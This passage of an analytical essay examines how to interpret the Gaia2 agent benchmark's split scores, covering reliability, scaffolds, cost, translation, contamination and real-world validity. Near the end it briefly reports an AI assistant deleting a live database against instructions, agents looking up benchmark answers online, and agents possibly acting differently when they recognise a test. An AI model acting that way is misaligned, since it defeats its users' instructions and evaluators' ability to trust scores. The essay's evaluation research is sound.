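The mean can also make very different agents look alike. GPT-5 (low) scores 34.6 overall and Claude 4 Sonnet scores 34.8. GPT-5 is 15 points ahead on Ambiguity, while Claude is 8 points ahead on Adaptability and 6 ahead on Time. Without Time, GPT-5 leads 39.9 to 39.3.

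### When is a subscore worth reporting?

Designers of school and professional exams have long faced the same question. An exam may report separate marks for algebra and geometry, but a short geometry section gives a noisy mark, and the total mark may be a better guide to a student's ability in geometry.

Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed that a subscore is worth reporting only if it predicts a student's true subscore better than the total score does. The true subscore is the average the student would get over endless similar sections. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, states this condition in terms of reliability, the share of the variation in a subscore that reflects real differences between people. Reliability must exceed the share of the variation in true subscores that the total score can predict.

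Many subscores provide no useful information beyond the total score. *Calculating the number of marks needed in a subtest*, a paper from the exam organization Cambridge Assessment, reports on 94 subtests from 25 exams. Only 16 of them added information to the total, and those were either long or tested relatively distinct abilities.

The next table shows the results of a rough version of Haberman's test on Gaia2, with models in place of students, calculated using the wider margins of error. Each figure is the estimated share of the real differences between models on a split that can be predicted from the given score.

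| Split | Predicted by the split's own score | Predicted by the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Search | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Ambiguity | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Adaptability | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Time | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Noise | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Agent2Agent | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The Time score passes the test easily, even though it is the least reliable of the seven. The Noise score fails because, on these figures, the overall score is a better guide to how a model copes with noise. With the published margins, the two scores are about equally good guides, so the Noise score would still add nothing.

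The other five pass, some of them narrowly. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method ignores the uncertainty from a limited sample, and fourteen rows are a very small sample. Much of Search's advantage comes from Grok-4. Without it, the overall score would predict 95 percent of the real differences on Search, leaving little for the Search score to add.

Ambiguity's advantage shows up across more models. If we predict each model's Ambiguity score from its Execution score, all three versions of GPT-5 score 4 to 12 points higher than predicted, and both versions of Claude 4 Sonnet score about 8 points lower. These differences would matter to someone choosing between GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, even though the correlation between Ambiguity and Execution scores is 0.89.

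The result also depends on which models are in the sample. Gaia2's models range from Llama 3.3 70B, which scores 7 percent on Execution, to GPT-5 (high), which scores 69 percent, and this wide range makes every split look reliable. In a comparison of three frontier models with similar scores, more of the differences would be noise, and some splits that pass here would probably fail.

### Is there a general factor in model scores?

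Other benchmarks show the same pattern as Gaia2. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that one component accounts for about half of the variation in a large set of benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

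Psychologists have found a similar general factor in human test scores since 1904. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, warns against overinterpreting this factor. A general factor statistically summarizes correlated scores, and a single underlying ability is only one possible cause of the correlations. Scores can also correlate because different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller skills. This seems a natural explanation for much of Gaia2's pattern, since almost every scenario requires an agent to read the apps and call tools correctly.

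Differences in age and size between models can also produce a general factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost every task. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor in one large set of scores appeared to mostly reflect model size. Gaia2's table mixes older and newer models, so part of its general factor may come from the difference in age.

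The factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer found that it accounted for 92 percent of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 percent after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The later figure is based on four models, so it is weak evidence of a decline. *APTBench* (2025) found weak and mostly negative correlations between general benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge and mathematics, and agent benchmarks such as tau2-bench. If that holds more widely, a factor that explains scores on agent tasks may not explain scores on general benchmarks.

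Averaging can also hide differences. Shi and colleagues compared 16 combinations of model and scaffold on more than 50 benchmarks. One component explained 67.1 percent of the variation in benchmark scores but only 32.0 percent of the variation in results on single tasks. Some of this gap must be noise, since a result on one task is much less reliable than an average over many, but Shi and colleagues conclude that averaging also removes real differences. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that language models with identical overall accuracy can disagree on 16 to 66 percent of individual questions.

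#### Do benchmark labels describe different abilities?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. One check is whether tests of the same ability agree with one another more than with tests of other abilities. Desai and colleagues found that knowledge and reasoning benchmarks often fail this check. Model rankings were about as similar between a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark as between two benchmarks of the same kind.

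Their example of a misleading label is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Gaia2's Ambiguity split may have a similar problem, because an agent can fail the yoga scenario through either poor searching or poor judgment.

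The clearest separation was between refusal (turning down harmful requests) and over-refusal (turning down harmless ones). Models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. Researchers had created the over-refusal benchmarks to catch a failure that the refusal benchmarks miss. Gaia2 could do the same for Ambiguity by adding a split in which the agent should act without asking. A model that scores well on Ambiguity by asking too readily would lose points there.

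Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a complex ability separately, which is a good reason to split scores by capability. They also recommend testing any other skills a task requires and adjusting the scores for them. Gaia2's results mostly lack this second step. Comparing each Noise run with a run without noise, or reporting a separate success rate for the first turn of Adaptability scenarios, would make the scores better measures of the abilities they are named after.

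Gaia2 at least assigns each core scenario to only one split. *OmniaBench* (2026), a benchmark with ten capability scores, counts each task towards every capability it involves. This reflects how tasks work more accurately, but it makes the scores overlap, so two scores may correlate only because they share many tasks.

### Why correlated splits can still help find faults

A correlation between scores describes a pattern across a group of models, but a developer usually wants to know what is wrong with one agent. Separate scores can help with that even when they are correlated. Height and weight are correlated too, but a doctor still learns something from measuring both in a patient who is tall and very thin.

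The correlation of 0.98 between Execution and Adaptability shows the difference. All fourteen rows come from the same simple scaffold, and in each row the Adaptability score is close to what the Execution score would suggest. But the two scores diverge when something affects only one of them. The fixed teams that Feng and colleagues tested solved about a quarter of the Execution scenarios and almost none of the Adaptability scenarios. Someone who had dropped the Adaptability split as redundant would have missed this.

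Correlations also don't measure how hard each split is. The fourteen rows average 32 percent on Execution and 19 percent on Adaptability. These averages show a developer that agents fail more often when someone replies with a change of plan, even if the models rank in the same order on both splits.

In practice, the splits are separate if developers can improve scores on one without improving scores on the others. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores, so a model that gets better at it improves everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker component of its data. Claude models score high on this component because they do well on agent tasks but worse on vision and advanced mathematics.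 Correlations alone can't settle the question, because they would look much the same in both worlds. A direct test for Gaia2 would be to train a model on the scenarios of one split and see whether its scores on the others rise too.

An unreliable split score is still not useful. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, accept that subscores can show test-takers where to improve, but not if the scores are too unreliable to believe or only repeat the total. A developer has an advantage over an examiner, because the developer can treat an unusual split score as a reason to look further. A two-point dip on Adaptability is probably due to chance and not worth investigating, but a 49-point gap like the one between Grok-4's Search and Execution scores is a good reason to read the logs, however strongly the two splits correlate in other models.

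## What besides the model changes a split score?

The scaffold, the reasoning effort, the language of the task and any training on the benchmark can all change a split score. Reasoning effort alone moves GPT-5 from seventh place overall to first among the fourteen models that Froger and colleagues tested.

### The scaffold

The same ReAct loop can suit some models better than others. At each step, a reasoning model produces long reasoning, then a short thought and a tool call. The loop keeps the thought, the call and its result, but discards the reasoning before the next step. The developers say this matches how Qwen's models are meant to be used but may not suit GPT-5 and Claude, which can interleave reasoning with tool calls.

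For example, in the task about the city where most of the user's friends live, a model may work out which conversations are group chats. If its short thought doesn't record the result, it may have to work this out again a few steps later, which takes time and gives it another chance to make a mistake. We found no measurement of how many points this takes off Gaia2 scores.

The developers did measure the effect of another restriction, which limits agents to one tool call per step. With parallel tool calling, an agent can send several calls at once, such as edits to ten contacts. The table shows how parallel calling changed the results on Execution.

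| Model | Score (points) | Average time (seconds) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | −6.3 | +71 | −1.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | +1.8 | −68 | −10.7 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | +3.0 | −64 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5 (low) | −1.0 | −435 | −13.0 |

GPT-5 (low) saved more than seven minutes per scenario and wrote about 5,100 fewer tokens, with almost the same score. The developers call the effect on scores marginal, which is fair for Claude and GPT-5. But Llama's score fell by almost half, from 13.8 to 7.5, and the model also became slower.

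They conclude that the limits they observed come from the models and not the scaffold. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the one-call limit wasn't holding the stronger models back. It doesn't show what would happen if the scaffold kept the model's reasoning.

Other benchmarks suggest that larger changes to the scaffold matter more. Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 54 benchmarks. Each model ran each benchmark three times in Terminus-2, which works through the command line, and three times in its own developer's scaffold (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI). After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found a 45-point gap between the best and worst models, but only a 9-point gap between the best and worst scaffolds.

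This comparison understates how much scaffolds matter to someone choosing among top models, because it includes the very small GPT-5 nano, which scored lowest. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differed by only about 11 points, little more than the scaffolds did.

The scaffold can change which model scores higher. On a set of 82 especially hard tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 28.0 percent in Codex but 19.5 percent in Terminus-2. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20.7 percent in Claude Code, which is below GPT-5.5's score in Codex but above its score in Terminus-2. These differences amount to only a few tasks, but a faulty scaffold can have a far larger effect. One that dropped tool calls left Kimi 2.6 with a score near zero.

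### Versions of Gaia2 in other software

Testing an agent such as Claude Code on Gaia2 requires connecting the simulated phone to other software. Shi and colleagues describe a Harbor version of Gaia2 with two modes. The native mode runs Meta's own agent on Meta's platform, while the command-line mode gives other agents access to the phone's tools through a helper program.

They checked the Harbor version in two ways. First, they ran the oracle actions, which passed in all 800 scenarios. They then ran the same agent in the original and Harbor versions, twice each on 100 scenarios, to see whether the scores agreed. But that agent was Meta's own, so the second check provides little evidence about the command-line mode that other agents would use.

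Neither check prevented a fault that kept scheduled events from firing, which made all four Gaia2 scenarios in the human review impossible to complete. One Claude Code run lasted 270 steps and 36 hours, and the agent got an empty list every time it checked for notifications.

The fault may affect many more scenarios. In Shi and colleagues' large comparison, 32 of the 100 Gaia2 scenarios gave the same result for all 16 combinations of model and scaffold, compared with an average of 11 percent of tasks across benchmarks. Every agent will fail a scenario that waits for an event that never comes, which could explain some of the 32, though others may be very easy or very hard. Gaia2 scores from this version may therefore be too low, especially on Adaptability and Time.

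MASEval's developers had not yet validated their version of Gaia2 against the original. Until someone validates a particular version and mode this way, it is safer to compare its scores only with one another.

### Reasoning effort

GPT-5 scored 18.2 overall with minimal reasoning, 34.6 with low and 42.1 with high. The first increase in effort raised the score by more than twice as much as the second, and the gains varied widely between splits:

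| Split | Minimal to low | Low to high |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | +20.8 | +16.5 |
| Search | +38.0 | +15.4 |
| Ambiguity | +19.0 | +12.3 |
| Adaptability | +11.0 | +10.2 |
| Time | −2.9 | −2.3 |
| Noise | +15.2 | +7.1 |
| Agent2Agent | +13.1 | −6.7 |

"GPT-5's Search score" could therefore mean 26, 64 or 80 percent. Reasoning matters less for some other models. Turning on thinking raised Claude 4 Sonnet's overall score by 3.0 points and Qwen3-235B's by 4.1.

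Running every model at its default setting can still mean comparing different effort levels, because developers choose different defaults. Shi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at medium effort and Claude Opus 4.6 at high. They warn that public leaderboards often show GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort, so its scores there may not match theirs.

### Budget and cost

More reasoning usually costs more, so Froger and colleagues also plot scores against cost. Their budget curve shows how many scenarios an agent solved for less than each spending limit per scenario. Suppose an agent solves 40 scenarios for under 10 cents each, another 20 for between 10 cents and a dollar, and none for more than a dollar. Its curve is at 40 for a 10-cent limit, rises to 60 at a dollar and then stays flat. A cheap agent may lead an expensive one at small budgets but fall behind it at larger ones.

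All the curves in the paper eventually flatten as the spending limit rises. The developers suggest that standard scaffolds, or the models themselves, lack something they need for further progress. But more computing power might still help if the model used it to think harder at each step. GPT-5 levels off at 34.6 percent at low effort but reaches 42.1 percent at high effort. Raising the spending limit only lets a run continue, and many runs end early because the agent has already made a mistake.

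A simpler measure is the cost per solved scenario, the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. Claude 4 Sonnet cost roughly three times as much per scenario as GPT-5 (low), and their success rates were almost equal, so each success also cost about three times as much. Claude was much faster, however. Its thinking version cost less per success than the plain one because it took fewer steps.

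Cost per success can make weak agents look better than they are. An agent that costs 5 cents per attempt and succeeds 10 percent of the time costs 50 cents per success. One that costs 40 cents per attempt and succeeds 60 percent of the time costs about 67 cents per success. The first is cheaper per success, but nine in ten of its attempts fail. A real phone has no verifier to show which attempt worked, and the failed ones may have sent emails to the wrong people.

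Cost also affected which models appear in the results. The developers left out Claude 4 Opus because it was slow and cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Their cost figures use prices from September 10, 2025, so the figures go out of date whenever a provider changes its prices, even if the model stays the same.

### The language of the task

Caciolai and colleagues measured how much agents' scores drop when the phone and the user's request are not in English. They translated the Execution, Search, Ambiguity and Adaptability splits into Mandarin, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish.

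Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, first translated the contents of each phone. A second step listed the names and terms that appear in several places, and Gemma used this list when it translated the requests and recorded solutions. Without the list, a user might ask about a meeting that has a different name in the calendar. The team left IDs and timestamps unchanged so that the verifier would still work, and adapted the judge's instructions, whose examples had all been in English.

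All seven agents did worse outside English on all four splits. The table gives averages over the seven, calculated from their pass@3 scores.

| Split | Score in English | Points lost | Share of score lost | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 74.7 | 16.1 | 21% | 9.3 to 27.0 |
| Search | 88.6 | 12.3 | 14% | 8.6 to 20.6 |
| Ambiguity | 41.5 | 10.3 | 25% | 6.2 to 14.0 |
| Adaptability | 59.0 | 8.3 | 14% | 2.3 to 16.3 |

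Scores fell by the most points on Execution, but by the largest percentage on Ambiguity. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than three points on Adaptability.

The drop may be larger than these figures for a user who gives an agent only one attempt. Outside English, Claude's score fell by an average of 9.1 points on pass@3 and 14.0 on pass@1, because it could often still solve a scenario but did so less reliably.

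The losses were largest in Mandarin, Japanese and Hindi. The team first ran the open-weight models with a limit of 131,000 tokens. Up to 20 percent of the Mandarin runs, 34 percent of the Japanese and 44 percent of the Hindi failed because they needed more, so the team raised the limit for those runs. A tester who kept the original limit would have recorded them as ordinary failures.

#### How much of the loss is the model's fault?

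Some of the loss comes from the translation. In one Search scenario, the user asks about events whose titles begin with "Research". The Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese versions translated "titles" with a word for job titles. Claude solved the English version in all three attempts but never solved these translations.

For Claude, the team attributes 55 percent of the loss to the model, 35 percent to translation and 10 percent to the verifier. Applying those shares to Claude's 14-point loss on pass@1 attributes about 8 points to the model. An AI system assigned the causes, and human reviewers agreed with it on 128 of 140 cases. The team didn't do this breakdown for the other models, so the share of the loss that comes from the model could be quite different for them.

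Using a larger model from the same family didn't remove the loss outside English. Among four sizes of Qwen 3.5, the loss on pass@1 rose from 8.1 points for the smallest model to 12.7 for the largest. But the largest also had a higher English score. By our calculation, it lost about 40 percent of that score, compared with about 45 percent for the smallest. Larger models therefore seem about as fragile outside English as smaller ones, or slightly less so.

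### Training on the benchmark

Meta designed Gaia2 for training as well as testing. Its verifier can supply the reward, and Froger and colleagues expect that models trained this way will eventually solve the benchmark. High scores are harder to interpret because the public scenarios come with their solutions, and a developer can train a model on the same scenarios that produce its published score. A model might also learn them by accident if they appear in its web training data.

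We found no test of whether current models have memorized Gaia2 scenarios. The translated version could help detect this, since a model that had memorized the English text would probably lose some of its advantage in another language. But models also score lower on translated tasks for other reasons, so a drop alone wouldn't prove memorization.

Shi and colleagues warn that agents with internet access can sometimes look up a benchmark's published solutions during a run, even if they haven't seen the answers before the test. A general-purpose agent with a web browser might do this, but an agent limited to the phone's tools can't.

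Some researchers train on Gaia2 openly and keep separate scenarios for testing. Feng and colleagues trained on 512 of the 640 scenarios in Execution, Search, Adaptability and Time, and tested on the other 128. Their adjustable team beat a single agent by about 12 percentage points on both Execution and Adaptability, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from training and how much from having a team.

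Testing on new scenarios rules out simple memorization of answers, but the training and test scenarios still have a lot in common. Gaia2 has only ten phones, so 512 training scenarios come to about 51 per phone. Unless the researchers set whole phones aside, an agent could learn facts about the invented people who reappear in the test. It could also learn the verifier's rule against repeated calls and the annotators' habits, such as when they expect a report to the user. This would raise its score without making it better at errands on an unfamiliar phone.

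Testing on phones not used in training would be a stricter check, and testing on a different benchmark would be stricter still. Gains can differ greatly between benchmarks. For example, the Nex-N1 training helped DeepSeek V3.1 far more on tau2-bench than on Gaia2.

An agent's score after training on Gaia2 shows how well it can do after practice on very similar tasks. The score is useful for comparing training methods that used the same scenarios, but it isn't directly comparable with the score of a model that had no such practice. On its own, it is weak evidence of a general improvement in search or adaptability.

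### What should a published split score state?

A reader needs the following details to interpret a split score or repeat the test:

- **Model:** its exact name and version, the dates of the runs, and the reasoning effort.
- **Limits:** how much text the model could take in and write, and the maximum number of steps and amount of time.
- **Scaffold:** its name and version, whether it keeps earlier reasoning, and whether it allows parallel calls.
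- **Environment:** the version of Gaia2, the language, the notification setting, and whether the clock counted thinking time. For a version in other software, the score should come with a comparison against the original in the same mode.
- **Scoring:** the version of the verifier, the judge model, the number of scenarios and runs, and whether the score is pass@1 or pass@3.
- **Excluded runs:** which runs the testers repeated or left out, and why. Shi and colleagues repeated runs that failed because of a provider outage, for example, but not those in which the agent ran out of time.
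- **Cost:** the average cost per attempt and the date of the prices.
- **Training:** whether the developer trained the model or any other part of the agent on Gaia2, and if so, on which scenarios and phones.

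## Do split scores predict how an agent does in real work?

We know of no study that directly compares Gaia2's split scores with how well agents serve real users, so we have to rely on evidence from other benchmarks.

The Gaia2 paper calls the capabilities it tests necessary but not sufficient for a general assistant. If that is right, an agent could score high on every split without being competent at general work.

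### How far is the simulated phone from a real one?

In Gaia2, the agent calls functions with clear names and inputs. On a real phone or computer, it often has to use screens designed for people. Krsteski and colleagues collected results from many agent benchmarks and took the best agent's result on each task. The combined score from these results was 0.97 on function-calling benchmarks but only 0.71 on those with a graphical interface. The tasks also differ, so the interface may not explain the whole gap.

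Gaia2's requests are also clearer than most real ones, because annotators had to write requests that left little room for choice. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of industrial-maintenance agents in which the success rate fell from 80.6 to 48.6 percent when the researchers phrased the questions loosely, as machine operators would. According to *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark built from commercial tasks, real tasks often have unstated constraints, and experts judge the results by several standards, which change over time.

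Many real tasks are also longer than Gaia2's Time scenarios, which fit into five minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

Gaia2 covers only one consumer setting. Froger and colleagues argue that their platform extends naturally to office computers and customer support, because a chat tool can look the same to an agent in each setting. That supports reusing the software, but it doesn't show that scores would carry over to those settings. In the maintenance test, where all scenarios had the same format, agents passed 84.1 percent of those about bearings but only 42.7 percent of those about motors.

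Commercial products also use more elaborate scaffolds than Gaia2's ReAct loop. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, reports that his company's product scored 11 points higher on spreadsheet tasks than its underlying model scored on the public leaderboard. This is a vendor's test of its own product, but it suggests that a bare model's score can understate how well a product built on it performs.

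Gaia2 can underestimate agents in other ways. Its verifier fails agents for some harmless repeated actions, and its simulated user never helps an agent that asks a sensible question. So we can't assume agents always do worse in real use than on the benchmark.

### What do we know about human performance?

An average annotator can solve every task, but Froger and colleagues don't report how often people succeed on the first attempt, so an agent's pass@1 can't be compared with a human rate. People make mistakes too, and someone editing ten contacts by hand may well get one wrong.

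The annotators were slower than all the models, partly because they used the simulator's graphical interface instead of a real phone. If those models included GPT-5 (high), which missed every deadline on the Time split, it is unclear whether "can solve every task" includes meeting the deadlines.

A better baseline would give people one attempt at each scenario and grade them with the same verifier. It would also show how often the verifier rejects a solution that a sensible person would consider correct.

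### Do users prefer the agents that score higher?

The closest evidence involves two of the models Gaia2 tested. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) studied more than 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The platform assigned each new conversation to a model at random, and users could rate the agent's work from one to five stars.

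GPT-5 with high reasoning scored higher overall than Claude 4 Sonnet on Gaia2, 42.1 to 34.8, and beat it on six of seven related benchmarks, including the original GAIA. But users were 7.8 percent less satisfied with GPT-5, and they preferred Claude on four of the seven corresponding types of task.

Chen and colleagues also report a negative correlation between GPT-5's leads on the benchmarks and its leads in user ratings, given as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another. We calculate about +0.3 from the seven pairs of figures in their table. With so few pairs, none of these values is distinguishable from zero. The better evidence of a mismatch is that users preferred a different model from the one that scored best on the benchmarks.

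Even this evidence is limited, because users rated only about 5 percent of sessions and a satisfied user may have overlooked an error. Speed may explain part of the result, since GPT-5 (high) was slow on Gaia2 and people in a live session have to wait. If so, Gaia2's Time split, where Claude led, would have predicted the users' preference better than the overall score did, though comparing one pair of models isn't enough to establish that.

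Expert judgment can also differ from automatic grading. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which software maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have accepted the changes at a rate about 24 percentage points below the automated SWE-bench scores.

### Do rankings hold on new tasks?

A weaker test of a benchmark is whether its ranking holds on tasks the agents haven't seen. Patel and colleagues call this predictive validity and want leaderboards to report it. Their main evidence comes from a 149-team competition on industrial maintenance, which had a public leaderboard and a hidden final test.

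On the planning track, the two rankings correlated at 0.69 across 20 teams, though average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden test. On the execution track, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.64 to 0.45. That result is compatible with anything from a strong reversal to moderate agreement.

Patel and colleagues also cite a comparison of six agent benchmarks, in which correlations between rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. A good result on one benchmark is therefore some evidence of a good result on another, but the strength of that evidence depends on the pair. *PACE* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of prediction, citing studies in which combined scores on static benchmarks predicted which models people preferred, but it notes that human preference is quite different from success at agent tasks.

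A first test of this kind could use Gaia2's existing logs to rank the models on nine of the ten simulated phones and check whether the ranking holds on the tenth. Even a stable ranking wouldn't show how the models would do on real phones. Patel and colleagues admit that their own proposal has the same limit, because they have no data on outcomes such as how often human operators overrule an agent.

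Companies that run agents have such data. According to *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), teams in 75 percent of its case studies used no benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests. A company could check whether split scores predict real performance by running several models on Gaia2 and comparing the scores with its own records of failed or corrected tasks.

### How reliable are agents that score well?

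An agent may succeed often and still be hard to rely on. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this with twelve metrics in four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have the same outcome and use similar steps and resources.
- **Robustness:** how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or the user rephrases the request.
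- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the harm is.

They ran 15 models five times per task on GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from tau-bench, leaving out 24 airline tasks with known errors. They calculated outcome consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task gets 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five gets 0.36.

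The table shows the range of results on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which includes a later correction to the consistency metric.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 80% |
| Overall reliability (without safety) | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Robustness to tool failures | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Confidence separates successes from failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.75 |

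The most accurate agent scored only 0.54 on the last measure, so its confidence was almost no help in telling which tasks it had solved. This matters to a user who wants to check only the doubtful results. Gaia2 doesn't measure this because it doesn't ask agents how confident they are.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. The reliability finding depends partly on how they average the metrics. Many agents were already near the maximum for handling tool failures, which leaves the overall score less room to rise. An agent can also score high on consistency by failing every time. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 on consistency, well above some agents that solved about half their tasks.

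The same formula works on Gaia2. We applied it to the repeated English runs by Caciolai and colleagues:

| Model | Execution consistency | Search consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

These figures come from three runs per scenario, which tends to give higher values than five runs would, so they aren't directly comparable with Princeton's. But they show that an agent's consistency can depend on the kind of task. GPT-5.4 was more consistent than Claude on Search and much less consistent on Execution.

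*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) recommends that once most agents can solve a benchmark, researchers measure reliability, efficiency and how much an agent helps a human partner, instead of just replacing the benchmark. These measures could keep the benchmark useful, and Gaia2's Search split is a good candidate for them.

### What do tests of professional work add?

Several tests from late 2026 group tasks by field of work rather than kind of difficulty. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law. When it appeared in November 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12 percent.

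Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) explain in the post that introduced the test that they wanted tasks hard enough to challenge the best models. They chose fields where they expect AI to be most valuable and deliberately left out others, such as insurance and government. The result therefore doesn't mean that agents fail at 88 percent of professional work.

The results still show differences that Gaia2 can't, because Gaia2's errands need no specialist knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 led in chip design, while GPT-6 Astra led in materials science. With only about 19 tasks per field, small leads may be due to chance. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, so those scores can't show which model is closest to being useful there.

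Scores by field can also reflect things other than ability. Kan and colleagues say that safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology and cybersecurity. A low biology score may therefore mean that a filter blocked the model, just as a zero on Gaia2's Time split may mean that the model was slow.

Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) presents a Google DeepMind test with 200 tasks from 10 industries. Agents use files such as engineering drawings and medical scans to produce reports, spreadsheets or slides. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, meeting 57 percent of the harder grading criteria by weight. Gemini 4 Carbon came within about two points at a fifth of the cost per task.

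No model led in all ten industries. Gemini 4 Carbon was best in healthcare, for example, so a hospital might choose it over the overall leader. But a developer couldn't tell from a low healthcare score whether the agent had misread a scan, overlooked a file or written a poor report. Scores split by capability are more useful for that, provided the scenarios isolate each difficulty well enough.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks in four scenarios and rates agents by comparing their work in pairs on task success, analysis and presentation. This can separate two correct answers when one is much easier to use, while Gaia2 would give both the same mark. But these ratings only rank agents, so even the top agent's work might not be good enough to send to a client.

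A test could label every task by both field and difficulty, but it would have to be large. If MKA's 200 tasks were spread evenly over ten industries and five difficulties, each combination would have only four tasks.

### Can a split score support a safety judgment?

A low split score can be a good reason not to let an agent act unsupervised. If an agent often overlooks contradictions in Ambiguity scenarios, for example, it should probably need its user's approval for each deletion or purchase. A high score is weaker evidence that an agent can act unsupervised, because it doesn't show how bad the remaining failures are. In Gaia2, saving the same flat twice counts as one failed run, and so does emailing private information to the wrong person.

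Rabanser and colleagues score the severity of rule-breaking separately and leave safety out of their overall average, so that many harmless runs can't hide a rare disaster. They cite a real case in which an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. AutomationBench-AA, which covers business software, gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks a guardrail. But an ordinary failure may also score zero, so the score alone doesn't show how often the agent broke a rule.

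Gaia2 is also too small to rule out rare harm. If an agent did nothing harmful in all 800 core scenarios, its true rate of harm could still be as high as about 0.4 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an agent that runs 20 errands a day would take a harmful action about every two weeks. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper* that unsupervised agents in high-stakes work need an accuracy of at least 99.9 percent. Even with no failures, a test would need about 3,000 independent scenarios to support that figure.

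The score misses some harm because the verifier doesn't check read actions. An agent could open private messages unrelated to the errand and still pass, which might be a serious breach in a real company.

An agent may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. While auditing their GAIA runs, Princeton's tracker team found that agents could see the benchmark's name in file paths. In many cases, an agent had gone straight to a website that held the answers. The team removed the name and blocked common answer sites. A Gaia2 agent might also notice that the phone is simulated and act more carefully than it would on a real one. A split score can't show this, because it includes no runs in which the agent believed the errand was real.
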